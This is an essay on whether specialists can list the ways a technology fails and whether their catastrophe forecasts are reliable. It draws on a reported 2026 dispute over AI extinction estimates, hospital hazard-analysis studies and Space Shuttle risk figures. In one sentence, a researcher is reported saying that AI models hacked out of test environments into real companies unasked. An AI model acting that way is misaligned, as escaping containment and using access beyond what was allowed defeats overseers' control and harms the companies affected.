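# Can technical experts foresee how advanced technology fails, and are their predictions of catastrophe reliable?

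## The question and the terms it needs

Specialists who work on a dangerous technology list the ways it could go wrong, so that somebody can guard against them, and some also estimate how likely it is to end in disaster. Engineers have long done both for reactors, aircraft and spacecraft. Artificial intelligence researchers now do both for the systems they build, and some of their estimates are of the chance that everyone on Earth dies. Without further argument, a specialist's weakness at listing failures does not show that their estimate of disaster is worthless, nor does skill at building the technology show that it is sound. People often draw the first conclusion in public argument, and others draw the second.

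### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social platform X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", that the people building AI seriously believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that he had heard executives who sounded measured in the press admit to fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the posts. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts their audience at more than 100 million people overnight.

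Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied within about an hour and a half. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that senior employees tended to worry more than junior ones, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also agreed with Coxon, but wrote that he did not know what probability he gave to literal extinction, though he thought humanity would need a good deal of luck.

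Sceptics suspected that the warnings were marketing. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, answered that he would give up his stake in the company for a 1% better chance of survival. Other critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* and the science writer Philip Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, asked why the builders' opinions should count at all. The editors at Axios called the warnings impossible to validate but thought it reckless to ignore people who work with models that the public has not seen. A growing number of lawmakers in Washington asked for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's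 *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

### Three claims

Motives aside, much of the scepticism about such warnings draws on three claims:

- (a) Specialists cannot list most of the ways in which a complex technology fails.
- (b) Specialists' forecasts of catastrophe are unreliable.
- (c) The truth of (a) is a reason to believe (b).

Researchers test analysts' lists of possible failures by comparing them with what later broke, and test forecasts by scoring them against events. A specialist could do badly on one test and well on the other, so evidence that engineers miss failures does not show how accurate their forecasts are.

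Writers seldom explain how the two parts of the question connect. The philosopher Don Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, opens his case against fear of an AI apocalypse with the "wretched" record of technology forecasting. His main example is a 1937 report to President Roosevelt that missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and computers, although the scientific basis for nearly all of these already existed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, arguing against what he saw as hysteria about AI, listed limited imagination among the common mistakes in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told a meeting of radiologists that what people fear from a new technology tends to be very different from what then happens, as Klenske (2025) reported in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*.

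Howard's example does not clearly support his conclusion. The 1937 panel made errors of omission, leaving out things that later came about. Predicting a catastrophe that never arrives is a different error, a false alarm, and a long record of omissions is not evidence of false alarms. One of the panel's omissions, nuclear energy, led within eight years to a weapon that destroyed cities, so a reader could take the same report as a reason to fear surprises more.

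So (c) needs its own argument. Its defender might try to show that a single defect produces both errors. For instance, people who cannot picture the real failures might imagine one vivid, mistaken story instead and give it a high probability. That could be true of some forecasters, but a long list of things they missed would not be enough to show it.

### That, how, when and how bad

"Foresee" can mean predicting that harm will happen, how it will happen, when, or how bad it will be. A person may be right about one of these and wrong about another.

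Suppose the owner of a sixteen-year-old car tells her family that it will break down before the end of the year. She expects the battery to die on a cold morning in December, which would cost her a taxi fare and a new battery. In June the timing belt snaps on the motorway and wrecks the engine. She correctly predicted that the car would fail that year, but she was wrong about the part and the season, and she underestimated the damage by thousands of pounds. A mechanic who mocked her theory about the battery would have been right to reject it, but her family would still have done well to heed her warning.

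The forecasts circulating in September 2026 differ on all of these points. The table compares Coxon's and Hubinger's statements with others that reporters were quoting, including figures from two Axios articles, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The second article covers a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland.

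| Who | How bad | When | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on what AI's builders believe | everyone killed | by the end of the decade | "could" | Axios |
| Hubinger | everyone killed | within ten years | above 10% | Axios |
| Marks, on what AI developers believe | extinction or similarly bad | next few years | "could" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | extinction | no date reported | 10–20% | Axios |
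| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | things go "really, really badly" | no date reported | 25% | Axios |
| Typical machine learning researcher, 2022 survey | extinction or similarly severe | no date reported | 5% | Nolan |
| 272 experts | dangerous weapons capabilities, or mass harm that could kill millions | within five years | 20% | Axios |

These estimates cover different outcomes, so it would be a mistake to use them to rank people by how frightened they are. Amodei's 25% includes outcomes that Hubinger's figure leaves out, so the two men could agree completely. The wording of the last row would cover eight million deaths, which is a thousandth of the world's population. The wording of a question also affects the answer. In the same 2022 survey, the typical figure was 5% for AI advances in general but 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, even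 though losing control is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction.

The table has no column for how AI would cause a catastrophe, because most of these statements leave that out. According to the BBC report that Slashdot quoted in *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low and worried about later systems that improve themselves, but he did not explain how they would kill people. Others give an outline. For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths, in which people either use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Marcus wants much more than an outline. He argues that even if one grants a superintelligent machine with a motive, somebody still has to explain how it would manage to kill every last human, and he says he has never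 seen a sophisticated answer.

The car example shows that a forecaster can predict failure without knowing the mechanism if she has relevant experience to rely on. Old cars break down often and in dozens of ways, so the owner could expect a breakdown without knowing which part would fail. Nobody has comparable experience of a technology killing everyone. Marcus's demand for a mechanism therefore has some force against a confident forecast of extinction, more than it would have against a forecast that AI will cause serious accidents of some kind. It has less force against a forecaster whose estimate is 10% and already reflects uncertainty about the mechanism.

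### Six terms

A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which a system can go wrong. An inspector might list four for a domestic boiler, which can leak, lose pressure, fail to ignite or give off carbon monoxide. Service records then show that a fifth, a faulty circuit board, causes half of all breakdowns. The inspector listed 80% of the failure modes, but these account for only 50% of the breakdowns. Conversely, an analyst who misses many rare failure modes can still list the few that cause most breakdowns. Tim Gowers (2026) mentions in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that the mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman have tried to classify the ways in which AI might kill everyone.

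A *catastrophe forecast* is a stated probability, or a flat prediction, that a technology will cause mass death or human extinction. Hubinger's figure is one. Coxon's sentence comes close, but "could" gives no probability, and his main claim was about what his colleagues believed. Forecasts also need to state the period they cover before they can be compared. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about a 1.05% chance each year, since 0.9895 to the tenth power is about 0.9. Hubinger does not think the danger is the same every year, since he calls the present risk low.

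Even small differences in such a number matter, since Gowers, a mathematician, calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. Inside a laboratory, according to Axios, a "p(doom)" of 10% (researchers' slang for the probability of catastrophe) can be shorthand for very great uncertainty about something without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. An aviation engineer would normally base such a figure on flight hours and test data, whereas Hubinger's is a personal judgement, which is how he presented it.

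*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance and about 20 happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 60 happen, the stated chance was a third of what it should have been, and if only 2 happen, it was ten times too high. A well-calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella. A single forecast also can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If someone forecasts a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2036 and none happens, that doesn't prove the forecast right or wrong, because it gave that outcome a 90% chance.

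A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, and the *reference class* is the set someone has chosen as comparable. If 4 of a country's 200 dams failed within fifty years, the base rate of failure is 2%. If 20 of those dams are earth dams and 3 of the 4 failures were among them, the base rate for earth dams is 15%. An engineer judging a new earth dam would prefer the narrower class because its members are more alike, but its base rate is less reliable, since one more failure among those 20 dams would raise it to 20%.

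For AI, the estimated risk of catastrophe depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares the fear of AI with earlier predictions that nuclear war, pollution or overpopulation would bring down civilisation. None of those predictions has come true so far, so the base rate in that class is zero. Someone who thinks of AI as a more capable competitor, and looks at what happened to animals that met one, will start from a much higher figure.

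A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It gives the size of the step that a reader should take on hearing the evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff at AI companies would issue public warnings 80% of the time if their technology were going to cause a catastrophe, and 40% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 2. A reader who started at a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, should move to odds of 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. If sceptics are right that the warnings are marketing, and staff would issue them just as often about a harmless product, the ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 5%. To lower the probability below 5%, a critic needs evidence that is more likely to appear if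 the technology is safe than if it is not.

### Kinds of expert

News reports in September tended to call anyone who had worked at an AI company an expert. At least four kinds of knowledge are relevant to forecasting a catastrophe, and few people have more than two of them.

A builder makes the technology work. Coxon, who trained models, is one, and could speak with authority about how quickly models were improving and what his colleagues said about them. A safety analyst studies how a system fails and what would prevent the failure. Hubinger and Marks do this for AI, much as engineers trace possible accidents through a nuclear plant. Marks drew on that kind of knowledge when, as Nolan reports, he pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

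A scientist of the hazard understands what would directly cause the deaths, but may know nothing about the technology that led to it. If someone used an AI model to help design a pandemic, this scientist would be a virologist or an epidemiologist. Builders, safety analysts and scientists of the hazard are all *domain experts*, because they have specialist knowledge of the technology or of the harm. A skilled generalist forecaster has neither kind of knowledge, but habitually chooses reference classes with care and revises estimates in small steps. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

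Assessing the pandemic case takes several kinds of expertise. A builder can judge whether the next model is likely to give competent laboratory advice, and a safety analyst can judge whether its safeguards would hold against a determined user. Only the virologist can say much about whether the resulting pathogen would spread and how many people it might kill. A superforecaster can look at how often groups with such intentions have carried them out. A single probability of extinction draws on all of this knowledge. For a loss of control to superintelligence, it is hard even to say who the scientist of the hazard would be, because the hazard does not exist yet.

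Most people who have to judge such a number belong to none of these groups. Gowers considers himself one of these people. He says he agreed to advise a new AI safety institute partly because he did not know how worried he should be.

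## How specialists list what can go wrong, and what the lists omit

A *hazard analysis* is a structured attempt to list the ways a system could fail before it does. Two of the most common methods are failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts work out what would happen if each part of a system failed, and fault tree analysis, in which they work backward from an accident to its possible causes. Aircraft and car makers used the first method long before hospitals adopted it in the 1990s, and hospitals have since produced some of the clearest evidence of how much such lists leave out.

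### A doorbell analysed twice

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) explains some of its terms using a doorbell made up of a push-button switch, a battery, a bell struck by an electromagnet, and connecting wires.

For a failure mode and effects analysis, a team first decides what to analyse, such as this doorbell over one year of ordinary use. It then maps how the parts work together. Pressing the button closes the switch, current flows from the battery to the electromagnet, and a clapper hits the bell. Next, the team lists the ways each part could fail, with the possible causes and the effect of each failure. Many teams also score every failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and address the failure modes with the highest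 numbers first. The failure modes below come from the manual, but the scores and some of the causes are invented.

| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Severity × probability × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | low voltage | leaking casing | bell stays silent | 5 × 8 × 7 = 280 |
| Switch | fails to make contact | corrosion | bell stays silent | 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 |
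| Bell unit | clapper sticks | corrosion | bell stays silent | 5 × 3 × 7 = 105 |
| Wire | open circuit | wear | bell stays silent | 5 × 2 × 7 = 70 |
| Switch | fails to break contact | jammed button | bell keeps ringing | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 |

A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks one unwanted event down into its possible causes. The analyst writes the event at the top, such as "the bell stays silent when someone presses the button", and lists only its immediate causes underneath. For the bell, these are a switch that makes no contact, a battery that supplies no power, a bell unit that does not respond and a broken wire. Any one of these is enough to silence the bell, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at causes that have failure data or are not worth dividing further.

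If the householder adds a second battery as a backup, both batteries must fail before the bell loses power, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate. Suppose that in a year each battery has a 10% chance of failing, the switch 2%, and the bell unit and the wire 1% each. With one battery, the doorbell has about a 14% chance of failing. A second battery cuts the chance of losing power to 10% of 10%, or 1%, and the total falls to about 5%. This calculation assumes the batteries fail independently. If the householder bought both on the same day and they run down together, which engineers call a common cause failure, the doorbell's chance of failing stays near 14%.

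The table considers one failure at a time, so it omits combinations of failures. The tree covers only the event at the top, so it omits a bell that rings all night. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using both to identify a full set of accident sequences, but an analyst using both would still get no reminder that the householder might borrow the battery for a torch. The manual warns that one analyst cannot survey a complex system alone, and that the exercise is futile if it turns into filling in forms.

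Analysts can allow for failures they have not examined. In another of the manual's examples, a pair of amplifiers has two main failure modes and 28 minor ones. The analysts group the 28 as "other", estimate from experience that they make up 5% of amplifier failures, and assume that any of them would make the system fail. "Other" then accounts for half of the calculated risk. This works for amplifiers because engineers have seen many of them fail, but with a new technology somebody has to guess what share of failures to assign to "other".

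### Two hospital teams and one process

If a method finds most of the failure modes in a process, two competent teams that use it separately should produce similar lists. For *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited two teams in 2009 from two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each team analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics whose levels in the blood need checking.

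The two teams described the process in much the same way, with five main steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so together they found 83 distinct failures. They also scored the failures so differently that they would have tackled different problems first.

The overlap makes it possible to estimate how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning, known as capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and if a third of a later catch has marks, they infer that the first catch was about a third of the population. In the hospital case, the second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its own 50 failures were about 34% of the total:

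total = 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams found 83 of the failures, so both missed about 64. On this estimate, each team listed about a third of the failures, and the two together listed 56%.

The calculation assumes that both teams were searching the same fixed set of failures and that the researchers matched the entries correctly. If the two hospitals worked differently, some failures might have existed in only one. If the teams described the same failure in different words, the researchers might have counted it twice. Either problem would reduce the measured overlap and make the estimated total too high.

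The formula also assumes that the second team was as likely to find a failure the first had missed as one the first had found. This is rarely true of people with similar training, who notice the same obvious failures and overlook the same obscure ones. As an invented example, suppose a process has 300 failures, 100 obvious and 200 obscure, and each team has a 40% chance of spotting each obvious one and a 5% chance of spotting each obscure one. On average, each team would list 50 failures, 40 obvious and 10 obscure, and 16 or 17 would be on both lists, which almost exactly matches the hospital figures. The formula would give a total of about 150, half the true number, and more than 200 failures would be on neither list.

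Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, made a similar estimate for a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five people, matched by profession, analysed the service on the same day. One used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis and listed 72 risks. The other worked through "what if" questions and listed 61. Two researchers separately compared the lists and agreed only moderately on which entries matched, so they added a category of partial matches and counted each as half. That gave an estimated total of 190 risks. Counting partial matches as full ones would have given about 150, and ignoring them would have given about 260.

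Both groups in London also missed some of the same risks. They worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, which covered only what the service controlled. Earlier investigations of incidents had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between this service and others, such as their family doctors, but both lists largely omitted those risks. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics took blood samples. The estimate of 190 depends on the overlap between the two lists, so it does not account for failures that both groups were bound to miss.

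### Comparing the lists with what went wrong

To check whether the teams had listed the failures that cause the most problems, Shebl and colleagues compared the antibiotic lists with three years of incident reports from the two hospitals. Of the 22 relevant reports, 13 (59%) described a kind of failure that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were about omitted doses, and two were about antibiotics prescribed by the wrong route.

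The teams had overlooked omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Adding that one item to the list would have raised the share of incidents covered from 59% to 91%.

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found a similar gap at a British cancer centre. Seven specialists listed 36 failure modes in radiotherapy for lung cancer. The list covered 25 (66%) of the 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. Nine of the other 13 were delays or problems with appointment times. In two cases staff failed to take a scan that was due, and in another nobody told a patient that the aim of treatment had changed. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite an earlier radiotherapy study by Yang and colleagues in which the list missed 13 of 33 incidents.

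Many of the missed incidents at both the antibiotic hospitals and the cancer centre were things staff failed to do or did late. Gilmore and Rowbottom noticed that their team had mostly discussed wrong actions. They suspected that the scoring encouraged this, because a delay can distress a patient without causing physical harm that the team could score.

The first claim was that specialists cannot list most of the ways a complex technology fails. These studies support it better for failure modes than for incidents. One antibiotic team found perhaps a third of the failure modes, but the lists covered about three-fifths to two-thirds of the incidents staff later reported. Both coverage figures come from small numbers of reports, and staff report only a fraction of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up about 6% of the harmful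 events found by a review of patients' records. The reported incidents were also mild. None at the cancer centre harmed a patient, so comparing them with the list cannot show how well it would have covered a rare disaster.

The teams' scores were even less reliable than their lists. The antibiotic teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, but the staff who reported similar incidents expected them to recur about once a year. Under-reporting might explain some of that difference. The arithmetic is also flawed. The scores only put failures in order, and a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4, so multiplying them produces arbitrary results. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets 192, as does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Adding one point to severity raises the first product to 256 but the second only to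 216. At the cancer centre, treating the wrong patient got the maximum score for severity but came 31st out of 36 overall, because the team thought it rare and easy to detect.

### The car that would not start

Anyone who relies on a list needs some idea of how much it leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list is incomplete. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief and "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

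Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 of every 100 failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief, to which the first group had attributed 39 failures. The second group should therefore have attributed about 46.8 failures to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14. They attributed most of the missing failures to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, made the same mistake.

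The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average.

| Group | "All other problems", full tree | What it should have been, pruned tree | What people gave, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

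Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as the students. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics made about 41% of the needed adjustment and the students with the same tree made only 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part, and even they failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

This result differs from the hospital findings. The mechanics could surely have named an ignition fault if asked, but they gave such faults too little weight when the tree in front of them had no ignition branch. An expert may know about a failure and still not notice that it is missing from someone else's list.

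In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that a failure to start, from any cause, was less likely. So a short list can lower people's estimate of the total danger as well as distort how they divide it among causes. The estimate then leaves out much of the *unlisted risk*, the danger from failure modes that an analysis omitted or greatly underrated.

There could be more innocent explanations for the students' answers. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three:

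- **Availability.** People judge causes by how easily they come to mind, and the branches on the page bring some causes to mind and not others.
- **Ambiguity.** Some causes fit under more than one branch. If a reader counts a wiring fault under "battery" because the ignition branch has gone, the fault has only changed category.
- **Credibility.** Readers may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important, in which case a small "other" is a sensible inference.

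Russo and Kolzow tested whether the tree's credibility mattered by varying the story they told people about it. They also had people think of causes and, separately, sort causes into categories. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though people had clear ideas about what a credible tree should look like. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse. Part of the shortfall in the car experiment may therefore have come from how people sorted causes, but the rest looks like a real failure to think of what was missing.

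Slovic and colleagues also collected cases in which experts had overlooked or misjudged how a disaster could happen, and grouped them under six headings. Two are about how people behave. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misread what was wrong. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly damage rose. Two more are about how parts affect one another. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. The last two are about gaps in knowledge. People used the pesticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its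 side effects, and scientists were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems.

These cases were chosen because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often experts make such mistakes. They do show why checking parts one by one is not enough. At Browns Ferry, the danger came from where the cables were, and each cable could have passed inspection.

### What makes a list longer

Adding a second team gives the largest measured gain. In the antibiotic study, the second team found 33 failures beyond the first team's 50, an increase of two-thirds. A third team that was equally good and fully independent would find about 34% of the estimated 64 failures still missing, or 22 more. A team with the same training as the first two would probably find fewer.

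Team members can easily lose their independence. At the cancer centre, one physicist drafted a list of 34 failure modes and sent it to the rest of the team, who removed two and added four. This kept the exercise to about 30 hours of staff time. But the car experiment suggests that people who start with someone else's list tend to overlook what it omits, so it might be better for each member to write their own list before seeing the draft.

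It is less clear how much mixed expertise helps, because none of these studies compared a mixed team with one drawn from a single profession. The hospital teams were all mixed, and the one at the cancer centre included oncologists, physicists and radiographers. Shebl and colleagues asked 56 other staff to comment on the finished antibiotic lists, but only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had left out failures to check for allergies and to record a patient's weight and age. This suggests that an outside reader can find important gaps, though three replies are too few to estimate how often.

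Prompts can save time. In the London study, the group that answered "what if" questions listed 61 risks in two hours, while the other group took six hours to list 72. Some of the extra time went to scoring the risks and deciding which needed further analysis. Of the 12 risks that the slower group considered most serious, the quicker group fully matched none and partly matched five. Only one group used each method, so the differences could be due to the people rather than the prompts. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest another prompt, asking at every step what ensures that the step happens at all. That might have caught the omitted doses and the missed scans, but they did not test it.

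Incident records show a team what it failed to think of. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes to their 36 after reading two years of reports. In another radiotherapy study, *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, staff submitted 304 reports in a little over 15 months. Of these, 133 were relevant to the failure mode analysis, including all six events classed as adverse and 31 of the 32 near misses. But this method works only once a system is in use, and it adds only failures that have already happened and been reported.

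Engineers have also begun to try language models for hazard analysis. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which is about medical devices, cites a case study that used them for failure mode and effects analysis in radiation oncology. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), on the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, cites 2025 tests of them on product risks and on hazard and operability studies, a method that uses guide words to prompt a team. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a way for a model to check its own hazard analysis. To judge whether such tools make a list more complete, one would need to know how many real failures a model adds to those a competent team has already found, and how many false ones the team then has to remove.

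A model could serve as an extra team at little cost, but only if the human analysts write their own lists first. If several teams consult the same model before they start, their lists will overlap more. A capture-recapture estimate of how many failures they missed would then be lower, even if they had missed just as many as before.

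## How much danger engineers' estimates left out

When engineers estimate the risk of a reactor or a spacecraft and overlook a way it could fail, their estimate is too low. A few technologies have both an early estimate and a long record of use, so we can measure roughly how low the estimate was.

### Adding up a list of accidents

A *probabilistic risk assessment* estimates total risk by adding up the probabilities of listed accident scenarios. The first detailed one for nuclear power was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of 60 that worked on it for three years. They combined event trees with fault trees. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails, so each path is a possible accident.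 A fault tree, like the one for the doorbell, gives the probability that a particular safety system fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large pipe at a plant bursts once in 1,000 years and that the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100. The chance of the core melting this way is 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant also loses outside power once in 10 years, and all its backup cooling then fails 1 time in 5,000, which adds a chance of 1 in 50,000 a year. The total is 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000 a year.

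Now suppose that a flood could also melt the core, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, and nobody on the team thought of it. The real total is 13 in 100,000, or about 1 in 7,700, but the assessment still gives 1 in 33,000 because leaving an accident off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They conceded that nobody could prove their list of possible accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total much.

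Analysts also leave some things out on purpose. Assessments of nuclear plants normally consider one reactor at a time, cover only unintentional failures and assume that the staff take safety seriously (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*). They therefore don't normally cover an earthquake that disables several reactors at once. NASA's assessment of the Space Shuttle excluded spacewalks, hazards from the cargo and most work on the ground (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*). According to Orr (2015), who worked on the Shuttle's flight software, NASA included the risk of errors in that software only later, partly because of his own analysis.

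Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, managers and others contributed to the Shuttle assessment. They estimated the chance per mission of losing the spacecraft to each danger: 1 in 277 for small meteoroids or orbiting debris, 1 in 652 for a main engine failure, 1 in 840 for debris during the climb to orbit, 1 in 1,220 for a crew error on the way down and 1 in 1,530 for a solid rocket motor failure. These five made up two-thirds of the total risk, which they put at 1 in 85. By then NASA had lost two Shuttles in 129 flights, or 1 in 65, and Hamlin and colleagues were pleased with how well the figures agreed. But the analysts built this model after both accidents, with both causes in mind. Estimates made before the first accident are a harder test.

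### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle first flew in April 1981. NASA lost Challenger and its crew of seven during launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight. It lost Columbia and its crew of seven during re-entry in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights.

Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk from before the Challenger accident varied widely. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett cite two by contractors in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. J. H. Wiggins Co. relied on engineering judgement and estimated 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. In 1983 R. K. Weatherwax made more use of failure data and estimated about 1 in 35. The physicist Richard Feynman found a similar divide within NASA, where managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000 and working engineers gave roughly 1 in 100. He reported these in *Personal Observations on Reliability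 of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the accident.

The last two columns of the table show what each estimate would imply for 135 flights if the risk had stayed the same throughout.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| Wiggins, low end | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1 in 11,000 |
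| Wiggins, high end | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

The record almost rules out the managers' figure. Feynman pointed out that, at that rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had a better starting point: 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature solid rocket, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid rockets, so even that lower rate would have meant a risk of nearly 1 in 50 per flight from the boosters alone. NASA officials had answered that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

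The danger on the early flights was probably greater than even Weatherwax thought. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied the latest risk model, which included what NASA had learned in 30 years of flying, to earlier points in the programme. The estimated risk was about 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 by the time of the Challenger accident.

The reconstructed risks are also estimates. If the risk had been 1 in 10 on every flight, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row would have been about 8% (0.9^24). Either NASA was rather lucky until January 1986 or the 1 in 10 estimate is somewhat too high.

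John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme when the reconstruction came out, told a newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, as quoted by Pearlman (2011) in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. That is true of the exact figure, but Weatherwax's 1983 estimate was within a factor of four of the reconstructed risk, while the managers' estimate was off by a factor of about 10,000.

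Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much of the early risk a careful assessment would have captured. They took the reconstructed list of scenarios for the first flight and changed two entries, solid rocket motor failure and debris strikes during the climb, which later destroyed Challenger and Columbia. They replaced the high probabilities assigned in hindsight with the much lower ones NASA was using near the end of the programme. This reduced the total risk from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42, which they assumed a detailed assessment would have shown if neither accident had happened. Dividing the first risk by the second gives the *ratio of total to listed risk*, here about 3.5. The same calculation for later flights gave a ratio of about 5 just before the Challenger accident.

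Nobody carried out that detailed assessment in the 1980s, so the lower figure depends on a guess about what it would have contained. It might have given the motors a higher risk than Benjamin and colleagues assume. Weatherwax's figure gives the guess some support, since 1 in 35 is close to 1 in 42. The two entries to change were also chosen with knowledge of which accidents had happened, so both totals could still understate a danger that everyone underrated but that never destroyed a Shuttle.

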